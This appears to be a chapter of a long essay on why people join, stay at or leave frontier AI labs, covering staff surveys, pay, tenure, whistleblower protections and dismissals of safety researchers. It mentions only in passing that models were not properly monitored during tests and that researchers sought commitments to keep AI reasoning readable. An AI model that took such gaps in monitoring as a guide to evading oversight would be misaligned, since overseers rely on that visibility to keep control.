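Only a few dozen of the many thousands of people who have worked at frontier labs have explained in public why they joined or left, and they may not be typical. A good survey would settle much of the question of people's motives, but nobody appears to have published one. Researchers would take a random sample of staff at several labs, protect their anonymity, and ask what risks they see, why they took the job and what other offers they had. They would also question people who turned the labs down, and interview the same employees again a year or two later to see whether their views had changed.

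The closest attempt is an anonymous questionnaire from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for legal protection for employees of AI companies. AIWI has invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to fill it in. Coventry University's ethics board approved the questions. AIWI has promised a report, but no results seem to have come out as of early December 2026.

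The report will probably not settle why employees joined AI labs, because AIWI apparently doesn't ask them. It asks what concerns they have, what stops them from speaking up and how their companies respond. The respondents are volunteers, and AIWI, which exists to protect whistleblowers, has a stake in showing that employees are afraid to speak. It checks that anonymous respondents work at a lab partly by asking trivial questions that only an insider could answer and partly by monitoring metadata on how they complete the form. It also promises to collect no metadata, and this inconsistency might worry nervous employees.

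### What lab staff expect

Anthropic has surveyed its own staff on a much larger scale. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of employees with those of American adults in August 2026. The samples were 1,334 employees, about a quarter of the company, and 10,980 adults (Zhou, *How AI Is Reshaping Work*, 2026). Among the employees, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. Over half of the employees expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. When the researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, the median employee's answers implied that the American economy would grow by 17.1% in 2030, and the median adult's implied 5.4% (*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary, 2026).

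Among both Anthropic's staff and the public, people who thought AI would do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The staff seem to differ from the public mainly in expecting more of the technology, which helps explain why the first premise of the build-first argument, that someone will build AGI soon, can seem obvious inside a lab.

The published findings don't cover the other premises or why anyone works at Anthropic. Anthropic also ran the survey itself, and many respondents own shares that will be worth more if AI advances quickly. A company would find it hard to ask its own staff about their motives. Anthropic's earlier *Claude at Work Survey* began by asking for the employee's name. That does little harm in a survey about using Claude, but in a survey about motives, few people would admit under their own names that they had joined for the money.

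Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to be interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They spoke to the 25 who agreed for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

The lab researchers all took the idea of self-improving AI seriously and said their colleagues discussed it regularly. One said the company's leaders brought up the dangers themselves and "encourage us to think about them". Most of them saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research through steady improvement. The academics more often expected fundamental obstacles, and several had given the subject little thought. A PhD student said anyone who raised it at a university risked being "derided for being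 a bit of a crackpot".

The lab researchers did not agree on everything. One expected gradual change and objected to the "all or nothing" view of self-improvement. Another said these discussions went on at work even among people who did not believe in AGI. Leo Gao has likewise described colleagues at OpenAI who treat the work as just a job.

The study is better evidence of how people think than of how common each view is. Field and colleagues found ten of the 25 participants through professional contacts and recommendations, and most of the others because they had written about self-improving AI or taken part in workshops on related subjects. People at labs who had little interest in the topic were therefore unlikely to be in the sample. One author also devised the categories alone, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have sorted the answers the same way.

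### Why the labs and the universities disagree

The people Field and colleagues interviewed gave several explanations for the gap. Some at the labs said that "deep believers" leave academia to join the labs. A former lab researcher thought experience mattered more, because people inside had watched the models improve and had seen one objection after another turn out to be wrong. Sceptics said that labs depend on investors, so they have a reason to exaggerate. Academics said that university culture rewards criticism, and one lab researcher thought that professors kept quiet about AGI for fear of losing funding.

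Selection alone could produce a large gap. Suppose 10% of AI researchers expect AGI soon, and they are ten times as likely as the others to join a lab. They would then make up 53% of recruits, even if nobody changed their mind. Researchers could test this by surveying recruits before their first day. If selection explains the gap, recruits should already hold the views common at the labs. If experience explains it, their views should change after they start, and change most among those who work with the strongest unreleased models. If motivated reasoning explains it, their confidence should rise with the value of their shares, whatever they work on.

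Some evidence suggests that the labs recruit from a minority of AI researchers. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites this result and reports a much larger survey. In June and July 2024, the team contacted 99,516 people who had written AI papers. They analysed 4,260 responses, 77% of them from people at universities or research organisations.

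When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers for their biggest worry about AI, only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse with 10%, misinformation with 9% and job losses with 7%. Of the researchers who responded, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% in a survey of the British public.

The 3% is easy to misread, because a researcher might put the chance of human extinction at 10% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. Another 4% named alignment and control, which O'Donovan and colleagues counted separately. Researchers sound far more worried when a survey asks for probabilities. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that roughly 40% of respondents to an AI Impacts survey put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. O'Donovan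 and colleagues object that such questions treat researchers as if they could predict the future, and that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. They play down a weakness in their own survey. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who opened the questionnaire, but the answers they analysed came from only about 4% of the people they contacted.

They also cite a finding from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step away. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, however, the lab researchers were more certain than the academics, at least about the path to automated research. This is a small reason to suspect that something besides knowledge is making the lab researchers confident.

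### Where staff come from and how long they stay

Most new AI PhDs go to work for companies. Stanford's AI Index, which uses a survey of North American universities, found that 71% took jobs in industry in 2022, up from 41% in 2011. Roman Jurowetzki and colleagues found in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) that academics were more likely to move to industry if they worked on deep learning or were often cited. So a good machine learning researcher might join a company with the largest computers and the highest pay without holding any unusual belief about AGI.

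Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many were effective altruists, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). The company now has more than 5,000 employees. The forecaster Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people in the world worked full time on AI safety, so hiring all of them would not have filled Anthropic's posts. Former employees told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

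*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) also reports that junior posts made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring as AI agents took on more of the work. Hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgment and less on technical expertise. These findings come from the company's own records, which outsiders can't check. The shift matters because experienced engineers usually have several offers, so their choice of a lab reveals more about their motives than a graduate's first job does.

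The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that Anthropic's staff have been at the company for a median of roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*. Kedrosky has long warned of a bubble in AI spending, so he has a public position to defend. His estimate shows how fast Anthropic has hired but little about whether people want to stay, since a company that doubled its staff in nine months and lost nobody would have the same median.

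In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire reported that 80% of the people Anthropic had hired were still there two years later, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and almost eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. SignalFire invests in AI start-ups and promotes the recruitment database that produced these numbers. If the ratios compare raw numbers of people, they overstate Anthropic's appeal, because OpenAI and DeepMind were much larger and had more people to lose. Even so, far more engineers moved to Anthropic, the lab with the best reputation for safety, than left it for either rival.

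Programmes that train people for AI safety work publish little about where their graduates end up. MATS, a Berkeley programme, pairs newcomers with established researchers, some of whom work at frontier labs. When it surveyed its early graduates in 2024, 78% of those who replied were working on alignment. Graduates who had left the field were probably less likely to reply. The figure also covers alignment work anywhere, so it doesn't show how many had joined a lab. Some leaders of safety organisations complain that most such programmes serve as internships for the labs. Checking this would require the programmes to publish each graduate's employer and role after one year and after five, including those who moved from safety research to making models more capable.

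### What the labs pay

Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on employee compensation in the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 per employee per month. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir 2026) takes these figures from the company's updated prospectus. The average is about $1.3 million a year, but the typical employee probably gets less because a few very large packages raise it. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Pay on this scale can easily explain why people choose a lab over a university, but it explains much less about why they choose one of these two labs over the other.

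The rise in Anthropic's value makes moves there from OpenAI hard to interpret. Investors valued Anthropic at about $62 billion in March 2025, and the stock market now values it at around $1 trillion. An engineer who switched in early 2025 out of concern for safety also made one of the best financial decisions available in the industry. Many people expected the company to grow, though nobody could have been sure at the time that the move would pay off so well.

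Some people have turned down a lot of money. *Wired* reported in July 2025 that Meta had approached more than a dozen people at Thinking Machines, offering one of them over $1 billion, and that none had accepted. But they held shares in their own promising start-up, and one of its co-founders did move to Meta that October. Kabir mentions a researcher who joined Meta on a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion and left after a year. Such packages usually pay out over several years, so the researcher may have given up much of the money. Past a certain level, more money may matter less to people than what they work on and with whom.

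Promises to give money away are another clue to people's motives. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026), a former employee recalls that in 2022 a recruiter asked about pledging two-thirds of any equity to charity and said that all the co-founders had done so. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that he and his co-founders would give away 80% of their wealth. These pledges are better evidence than a statement of motives because they cost money, but they don't show that money is unimportant to the people who make them. An effective altruist who wants to fund good causes has a strong reason to seek a highly paid job, and directing billions of dollars also brings influence.

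Anthropic's stock market listing in November will provide a better test of why its staff joined. In *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, Palazzolo asks whether they will leave, since many have become millionaires or even billionaires. If they came mainly for the money, departures should rise once they can sell their shares, and the people with the most to sell should leave first. But some increase would be normal. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), the economist Shai Bernstein compared companies that went public with companies that filed to do so and then withdrew, and found that skilled inventors tended to leave after a listing. Departures from Anthropic would therefore be evidence of how much its mission matters to staff only if they differed from those at other newly listed companies. It would also help to know where people went, since retiring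 and joining METR suggest different motives.

Employees will also hold a class of shares that Anthropic created for them, which carries votes on limited matters and no economic rights. If employees ever have to choose between safety and the share price in one of those votes, the result may reveal more about their priorities than any survey.

### Mission, money, problems, status and colleagues

A leading lab offers a mission, money, interesting problems, status and gifted colleagues all at once, so these motives are hard to separate. The economist Scott Stern did this for biologists in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by comparing the job offers each person had received. He found that companies that let their scientists publish offered about a quarter less pay. Comparing offers to the same person accounts for the fact that better scientists get better offers from everyone. Nobody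 seems to have done this for AI labs, although their recruiters must know a good deal about the offers candidates turned down.

Belief in the mission best explains the choices that involved personal sacrifice. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose his OpenAI shares, and Benton left Anthropic for a nonprofit. It also explains who joined Anthropic early, when it was one of several small AI companies. It explains much less about the thousands who have joined since, because the job that sounded most responsible was by then also among the best paid.

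Interest in the work is probably an underrated reason for joining AI labs. Rotblat thought curiosity was the most common reason scientists stayed at Los Alamos, and a frontier lab gives researchers models and computing power that no university can match. Useful data would track what researchers do when a lab changes their access to computing power or their freedom to publish, but not their pay. Carlini's wish to publish fits this explanation, but he also wanted to publish for safety reasons, so his case doesn't separate interest from mission.

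Vendrov's account is unusual because people rarely admit to seeking status. Vendrov was leaning towards a two-month contract with OpenAI's governance team when an Anthropic co-founder mentioned being in regular contact with "the serious people" in Washington who were watching AI closely, and added, "They trust me." Vendrov wrote that "in retrospect, that was the moment I decided to join". Vendrov may have been drawn by status, or by the hope that the company could influence government, which is part of the build-first argument. Vendrov was recalling the gist of a conversation from four years earlier and warns readers not to take the memories as a description of Anthropic in general.

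If people join labs mainly for their colleagues, they should move in groups, and they often do. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI together. In January 2026 Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, two co-founders of Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI with Sam Schoenholz, another former OpenAI researcher. But friends also tend to share beliefs, so a group may move because its members agree about safety. To help separate these explanations, researchers could count how many colleagues follow a respected scientist who changes labs for a reason unrelated to the mission, such as a family move.

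The simplest explanation for this evidence is that the mix of motives changed as the companies grew. Belief in the mission strongly influenced who founded Anthropic and who joined it first. For most people who join a frontier lab now, the pay, the problems they would work on and the colleagues would be reason enough, so most would probably stay even if the build-first argument were refuted. The argument could still be right, since an engineer who came for the money may still be working for the safer lab.

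### Why stated motives are weak evidence

Employees' own explanations are the most plentiful evidence and some of the least reliable. Wanting AI to go well sounds better than wanting shares, both to an interviewer and to the employee. Someone with mixed motives can honestly report the best one. Employees also have to consider how their employers might react. OpenAI's old exit terms discouraged criticism, and The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws that protect whistleblowers.

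Amodei asks new Anthropic employees to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, according to *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down* (Fore, 2026). After five such conversations, he said, the other company "gets really sick of it". This is a clever way to put pressure on rivals, and it fits the race to the top. But recruits who know that their new boss hopes to hear a particular reason are more likely to give it, and they may come to believe it more firmly after giving it to a company they turned down.

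The same caution applies to the labs' critics. A professor who has turned down a lab, or never had an offer from one, also has a reason to prefer some explanations to others. Choices that require a person to give up money or standing are more informative, whichever side they support.

### Safety teams and everyone else

Most of the lab employees who have spoken publicly about extinction work on safety, and it would be a mistake to take their views as typical of their companies. Field's 2025 survey gives some idea of the difference. He emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, mostly authors of papers at a leading conference, and 111 replied. About 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. They rated their agreement with a series of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with these averages:

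| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Over three-quarters of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Safety researchers were far more worried than people in industry and more confident that current methods could produce AGI, but people in industry were the least likely to call safety work a waste of time.

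The samples behind the table are tiny. Every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. Most of the safety researchers in the survey came from a Cambridge fellowship that Field also belonged to, and "industry" includes many companies that are far from the frontier. Field found that the least worried respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety, and concluded that better explanations might help. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, so concern may also lead to familiarity.

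No published survey seems to compare a frontier lab's safety team with the rest of its staff. Events at OpenAI in 2024 suggest that the two groups can behave very differently. That August, Kokotajlo told *Fortune* that nearly half of the staff who worked on the long-term risks of AGI had left, reducing their number from about 30 to 16. He had resigned in protest himself, so he was not a neutral source, but several of the departures were public. Meanwhile the company, which had well over a thousand employees, kept growing quickly. Kokotajlo described people giving up individually, without coordination. If the most worried left first, those who stayed were less worried on average than the original team, even if none of them had changed their mind.

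## How the belief is kept up inside a company

A company can act on the build-first argument even if many of its staff doubt it. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a post by Kovarik on the forum LessWrong, gives a deliberately crude example. An AI company must choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world and a certain loss of 20% of its market share. If it followed only its financial interests, it would gamble, because shareholders would lose no more from the end of the world than from bankruptcy. Kovarik suggests that the company could gamble even if every employee would rather lose the market share. It might hire people who underrate the danger, lose or dismiss those who object, or keep its teams from comparing what they know.

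Nobody has to plan this. Companies that compete for long enough tend to acquire habits that protect revenue, regardless of why people introduced them. Kovarik meant only to show that a company can be reckless even if its employees are decent, and wanted to hear from people who knew which mechanisms were real.

### A staff without a settled view

Leo Gao, the OpenAI researcher who later called for the labs to slow down together, guessed in a reply to Kovarik's post that the vast majority of his colleagues did not think of extinction from AGI as a serious possibility, and that most probably did not take AGI itself very seriously. He compared them to Amazon employees, few of whom have strong opinions about the future of delivery drones. OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year he had been there. Recruits from other companies brought their old habits and clustered in what he called "googletowns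 and amazontowns".

Gao's account challenges the idea that a lab is full of believers. If most employees hold no firm view about AGI, there is less belief to explain, because only the people who decide what to train and release need to accept the build-first argument. Everyone else can write code for ordinary reasons. But Gao also said that colleagues "absolutely do argue" that someone else would do their work if they didn't, and that another company would carry on if OpenAI stopped. Many of them seem to use this argument mainly as a reply when somebody raises the question.

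Gao's description is one safety researcher's impression of a large company, formed before the attack on Hugging Face. The best check on it is the July 2026 statement on pacing. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, reports that 394 OpenAI employees signed it. They were about a third of the signatories but a small part of the company's several thousand staff. That fits Gao's description fairly well, although people can have many reasons for not signing a petition.

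Another reader objected that Gao treated it as normal for OpenAI employees to lack strong opinions about AGI, when this needed explaining. The company's early staff did have such opinions. If it now employs mostly people without them, the reader argued, it has in effect filtered out those who held them.

### Who comes in and who goes out

Hiring can bias a company's view of risk even if people outside are right on average. Suppose the true chance of catastrophe is 10%, and people's estimates are normally distributed around that figure with a standard deviation of three percentage points. If only people with estimates below 7% will take a job at the lab, that leaves about 16% of people, whose average estimate is 5.4%. The staff would sincerely underrate the danger by almost half.

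Hiring can select for the belief even if interviewers never ask about extinction. Gao called selective hiring "very real", but his example was people who fear AGI and refuse to join OpenAI. Kovarik adds that a company might favour applicants who are unlikely to speak up, perhaps by looking for "culture fit".

Labour economists test for discrimination by sending employers matched applications that differ in one respect. Researchers could test AI companies the same way, giving half the applicants a record of writing about extinction. At Anthropic the record might help, since the company has long recruited people who worry about AI. The filter there would instead be whether people who think AI is dangerous also think a careful company should build it, since those who think nobody should build it don't apply.

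Departures have a similar effect. Gao said that people who care a lot about the risk often become very stressed and leave. In his experience, most felt sidelined or unhappy, and OpenAI had not pushed them out. Kokotajlo was harsher, telling Fortune (2024) that people who focused mainly on AGI safety were "being increasingly marginalized". For him, the removal of three safety-minded directors after Altman's return in 2023 "sort of sealed the deal". In October 2026 Robinson, another OpenAI safety employee, resigned over the company's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. The Express Tribune reported the resignation under the headline *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

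How a company distributes money and promotions can make worried people feel sidelined even when nobody wishes them ill. Gao wrote that OpenAI rewards work that is obviously useful to it. He said alignment research gets a large boost if it improves a model's capabilities or prevents an embarrassing failure in a current product, so researchers drift from aligning AGI towards aligning the latest model. He was fairly sympathetic to the company, saying that a business has to allocate resources this way to survive and that people who do abstract research are lucky industry pays for any of it.

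A lab could use its own records to check whether employees who had raised a serious risk in writing left sooner than colleagues of the same rank and team who had not. If both groups left at the same rate, selective departure would be a poor explanation of what the remaining staff believe.

### What reaches the people who decide

Kovarik also imagines a danger that only someone who knew three separate facts could recognise. If three teams each know one of the facts and rarely talk to each other, nobody sees the danger or objects. Gao doubted that this explained much at OpenAI. He wrote that large companies have to work hard to get their teams talking at all, and that even when teams do talk, changing what they do often takes a lot of effort from leadership.

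The attack on Hugging Face supports him. In a letter to Altman on 29 October 2026, twenty House Democrats wrote that two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. The lawmakers took this account from *The New York Times*, so it is second-hand. If it is accurate, the executives heard the warning but gave more weight to the schedule.

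Investigators can use the same method after any serious incident. They can reconstruct who knew each fact and when, then check whether anyone with the power to stop the work knew all of them.

Division of information may matter more in future, because labs have good reasons to keep secrets. Amodei wants a crackdown on the theft of American models, and protecting an algorithm from spies also means hiding it from most employees. Secrecy can also discourage staff from telling outsiders about a danger. AIWI reports that in February 2026 OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that could search the company's Slack messages, emails and documents, and used it to work out which employees had had access to information that appeared in the press.

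### Shares and the wish to be right

Pay in shares gives employees a personal reason to oppose a slowdown. Suppose an employee has shares worth $2 million, and a year's pause would cut their value by 20% but lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one percentage point. The pause would cost her $400,000. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million, so by that measure the reduction in her own risk is worth $130,000. If she thought only of herself, she would oppose the pause. If she cared about a partner and two children as much as herself, the reduction would be worth $520,000 and she would support the pause. With shares worth $20 million, she would lose $4 million, and would support the pause only if she cared about roughly 30 other people as much as herself.

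Gao thought money mattered less than this suggests, especially to senior people. He guessed that very capable employees who mainly want money tend to leave after a few years to retire or start a company. Those who stay want to accomplish something great in machine learning, enjoy writing code, or like "being part of something important". A slowdown would threaten some of those rewards too. Comparing what employees say before and after a large share sale would be one way to separate the motives. If they had been keeping quiet because of their shares, they should become more critical after selling.

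Motivated reasoning is harder to detect because the people doing it don't notice. In a 1995 experiment, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the same evidence from a lawsuit and had them bargain over a settlement as plaintiff and defendant. Of the pairs who learned their sides before reading the evidence, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned them afterwards, apparently because knowing their side changed how students read the evidence. By analogy, a researcher who first thinks hard about AI risk after joining a lab should be more prone to this bias than one who reached a view beforehand.

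A lab could test its staff for bias by showing them a report of a real safety failure with the developer's name changed. If they judged the failure more harshly when the report named a rival, loyalty would be affecting their judgment.

But a biased person can still be right. Another reader of Kovarik's post pointed out that employees may sincerely support a risky decision because they think that if their company went bankrupt, someone worse would gain power. The reader was not sure these employees were wrong.

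### The weapons scientists of Livermore

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson had campaigned against nuclear weapons before studying the people who designed them. He spent about two years in the late 1980s in Livermore, California, home of one of America's two nuclear weapons design laboratories, and published *Nuclear Rites* in 1996. Since he couldn't enter the secret parts of the laboratory, he interviewed scientists and got to know them at church and socially.

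Gusterson found a more varied group than he had expected, including liberals, regular churchgoers and people who had opposed the Vietnam War. They had joined for interesting physics, excellent equipment, good pay and an escape from the pressure of university careers, and rarely out of enthusiasm for bombs. Most came to believe that they designed nuclear weapons so that nobody would ever use them, because a reliable arsenal deterred war. Gusterson argued that they learned this largely through the work. Secrecy set them apart from outsiders. Underground tests in Nevada were a kind of initiation, and when a bomb behaved as its designers had predicted, they felt that people could control such weapons.

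Much of this carries over to AI labs. Employees can join for the technical problems and the pay, then pick up a moral justification for the work on the job. Each model that a company releases without disaster can give its staff the same feeling of control, although there may have been no disaster because the model is still too weak to do much damage, as METR found at Anthropic. If Gusterson's account applies to AI labs, recruits should become more confident that the work is justified over their first few years, especially after their first big release.

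The comparison has several limits. Livermore's scientists worked for the government, held no equity in the weapons they built, and could lose their clearance or go to prison for revealing secrets. AI researchers move between rival companies and argue with their employers on social media. Deterrence also depends on leaving the weapon unused, whereas AI companies sell their products to as many people as they can. Finally, Livermore's scientists learned to feel safe, while Samuel Marks says that the more senior people at Anthropic are the more frightened ones. Working at an AI lab has plainly not taught all researchers that the danger is small, so if it teaches them anything similar, it is probably that building AI is the responsible answer to the danger.

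Gusterson also studied the anti-nuclear protesters and concluded that they had learned their fear in groups, much as the scientists had learned their confidence. Critics of AI labs have colleagues and meetings too, and reputations to protect, so showing that one side learned its beliefs in a group is not enough to dismiss them.

### Why OpenAI's staff backed Altman in 2023

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned, and they gave the mission as a reason. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), they wrote in a letter that the directors had "undermined our mission and company", and complained that the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That was close to a contradiction for anyone who held the build-first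 argument, because OpenAI could not make AGI safe if it no longer existed, but it would make sense to a director who thought OpenAI had become one of the dangerous builders.

Loyalty is another explanation. The Guardian reported that many employees posted the sentence "OpenAI is nothing without its people", and that one researcher wrote that everyone there was united and "this is not a civil war". Altman had hired many of them, and the board would not tell them what he had done wrong.

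They also had a lot of money at stake. A sale of employee shares that would have valued OpenAI at $86 billion was under way when the board acted, according to Fortune (2023), and the shares would have been worth little if the company collapsed. But money that people could collect that month can't explain every signature. If OpenAI's staff had doubled in a year, as Gao describes, half of them had been there for less than twelve months and had built up few shares. Even if everyone who refused to sign was a newcomer, more than 80% of the newcomers signed, though they may have been thinking of later gains.

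The strongest evidence of peer pressure comes from two of the company's leaders. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had expressed doubts about Altman's leadership to board members, and she and Sutskever had been documenting his conduct, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Sutskever had also voted to remove Altman, yet both signed the letter. Employees had pressed Sutskever over the weekend to change sides, *The Irish Times* reported, and he apologised in public before he signed. He may have signed out of real regret or fear that the company would collapse, but neither reason required him to trust Altman.

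The first employees who signed the letter threatening to quit risked their jobs, but once several hundred colleagues had signed and Microsoft had offered to hire them all, refusing was probably more uncomfortable than signing. A record of when each person signed, along with their shares and length of service, would help to separate these motives, as would a secret ballot. Without either, the letter is good evidence that the staff wanted OpenAI to survive under Altman, but it doesn't reliably show why. The directors were reportedly prepared to test whether people would really quit, but they gave way before anyone had to leave.

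### Exit terms and the right to warn

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit terms could also influence what people said after they left. Departing employees were asked to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kelsey Piper, who revealed the terms in *Vox*, reported that people who signed could not acknowledge that the agreement existed. Kokotajlo stood to lose about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth, according to AIWI. AIWI also cites a LessWrong post that counted over 500 former employees under such agreements.

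This affects how to read what OpenAI's former staff said, or didn't say, before that month. When a contract punishes people for criticising a company they have left, an outsider can't infer from their silence that most of them thought it was behaving well.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they protect people who report illegal acts, and the dangers the signatories feared were not yet illegal. The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that keep employees silent about risk, to give employees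 an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. Those who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

California's SB 53 met part of this request, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that legislators narrowed its protections late in the process. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out an ordinary engineer who notices one. Some companies have also improved their own rules. OpenAI updated its whistleblower policy after Anthropic had taken similar steps, according to The Information. But when AIWI ran a campaign asking AI companies to publish their policies, one of them sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

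AIWI has since collected 22 cases of people who spoke up at AI and technology companies, six of them named and sixteen anonymous. Its overview says that most of the named whistleblowers tried internal channels first and that all of their cases led to some change at the company. That success rate is misleading because AIWI chose its cases from more than 70, cases that become public are the most likely to have had an effect, and AIWI did not ask the companies for their side. Most of the named people worked at Google, Facebook, Tesla or Microsoft and were not warning about AGI. The anonymous cases, which span March 2025 to February 2026, are closer to the subject, since six of the sixteen concern OpenAI and five concern xAI.

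Outsiders often cannot judge whether a particular dismissal was retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objection to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that everyone still at the company can see this.

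### The dismissals of October 2026

Gao had written that people "don't really get fired" for caring about existential risk. The only arguable exception he knew of was Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024 in complicated circumstances. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers at once.

They were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and says the company told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI reasoning readable. According to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang had accidentally opened an executive's email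 using access the IT department had failed to remove, and says she reported it within minutes.

OpenAI described a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. A company whose models are worth stealing needs rules about sensitive information, but OpenAI has not published evidence that would let outsiders decide who is right.

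The effect on other employees doesn't depend on who is right. In their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak and colleagues wrote that staff had always been free to disagree openly and consult outside experts, and that former colleagues were now afraid to. If conduct that was normal one month is grounds for dismissal the next, they argued, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". People who don't know what they could be fired for tend to avoid even what is allowed. OpenAI could measure this by counting how many concerns its staff raise, and how often they contact outside evaluators, in the months before and after.

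### Open dissent

Employees have also disagreed with their companies in public and kept their jobs, which is hard to reconcile with strong conformity. In September 2026, after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, senior colleagues confirmed his warnings under their own names. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the debate over slowing down dominated American technology policy that month and that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that Altman talked to employees about slowing down after warnings, some of them from OpenAI's own scientists.

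OpenAI's staff had already won an argument over politics. Greg Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections). At a tense meeting in May, employees pressed the company's head of global affairs to clarify its links with the group, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June OpenAI publicly distanced itself from the group. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes the dispute using internal Slack messages. The victory may have been smaller than it looked, since one of the super PAC's operatives had described OpenAI as a "corporate funder" with "a say". Seven employees went further and gave more than $215,000 to a rival group that supports tighter safety rules, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political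 Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026).

This record fits Gao's divided company better than a company where everyone believes or everyone is too scared to speak. Kovarik's mechanisms also seem to work only partly, because people who fear extinction are still getting hired, learning about the risks and talking about them. But safety researchers did much of the talking, and it takes little courage to sign a statement that the company itself endorses. Most of the public dissent by current staff has been about speed, monitoring and regulation. Coxon rejected the race itself, but he did so as he was leaving. Few people inside have publicly said that their own company should stop building even if its rivals carry on, and a lab's openness would be better tested by how it treated an employee who said so.

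## AGI as faith, ideology and empire: the critics' accounts

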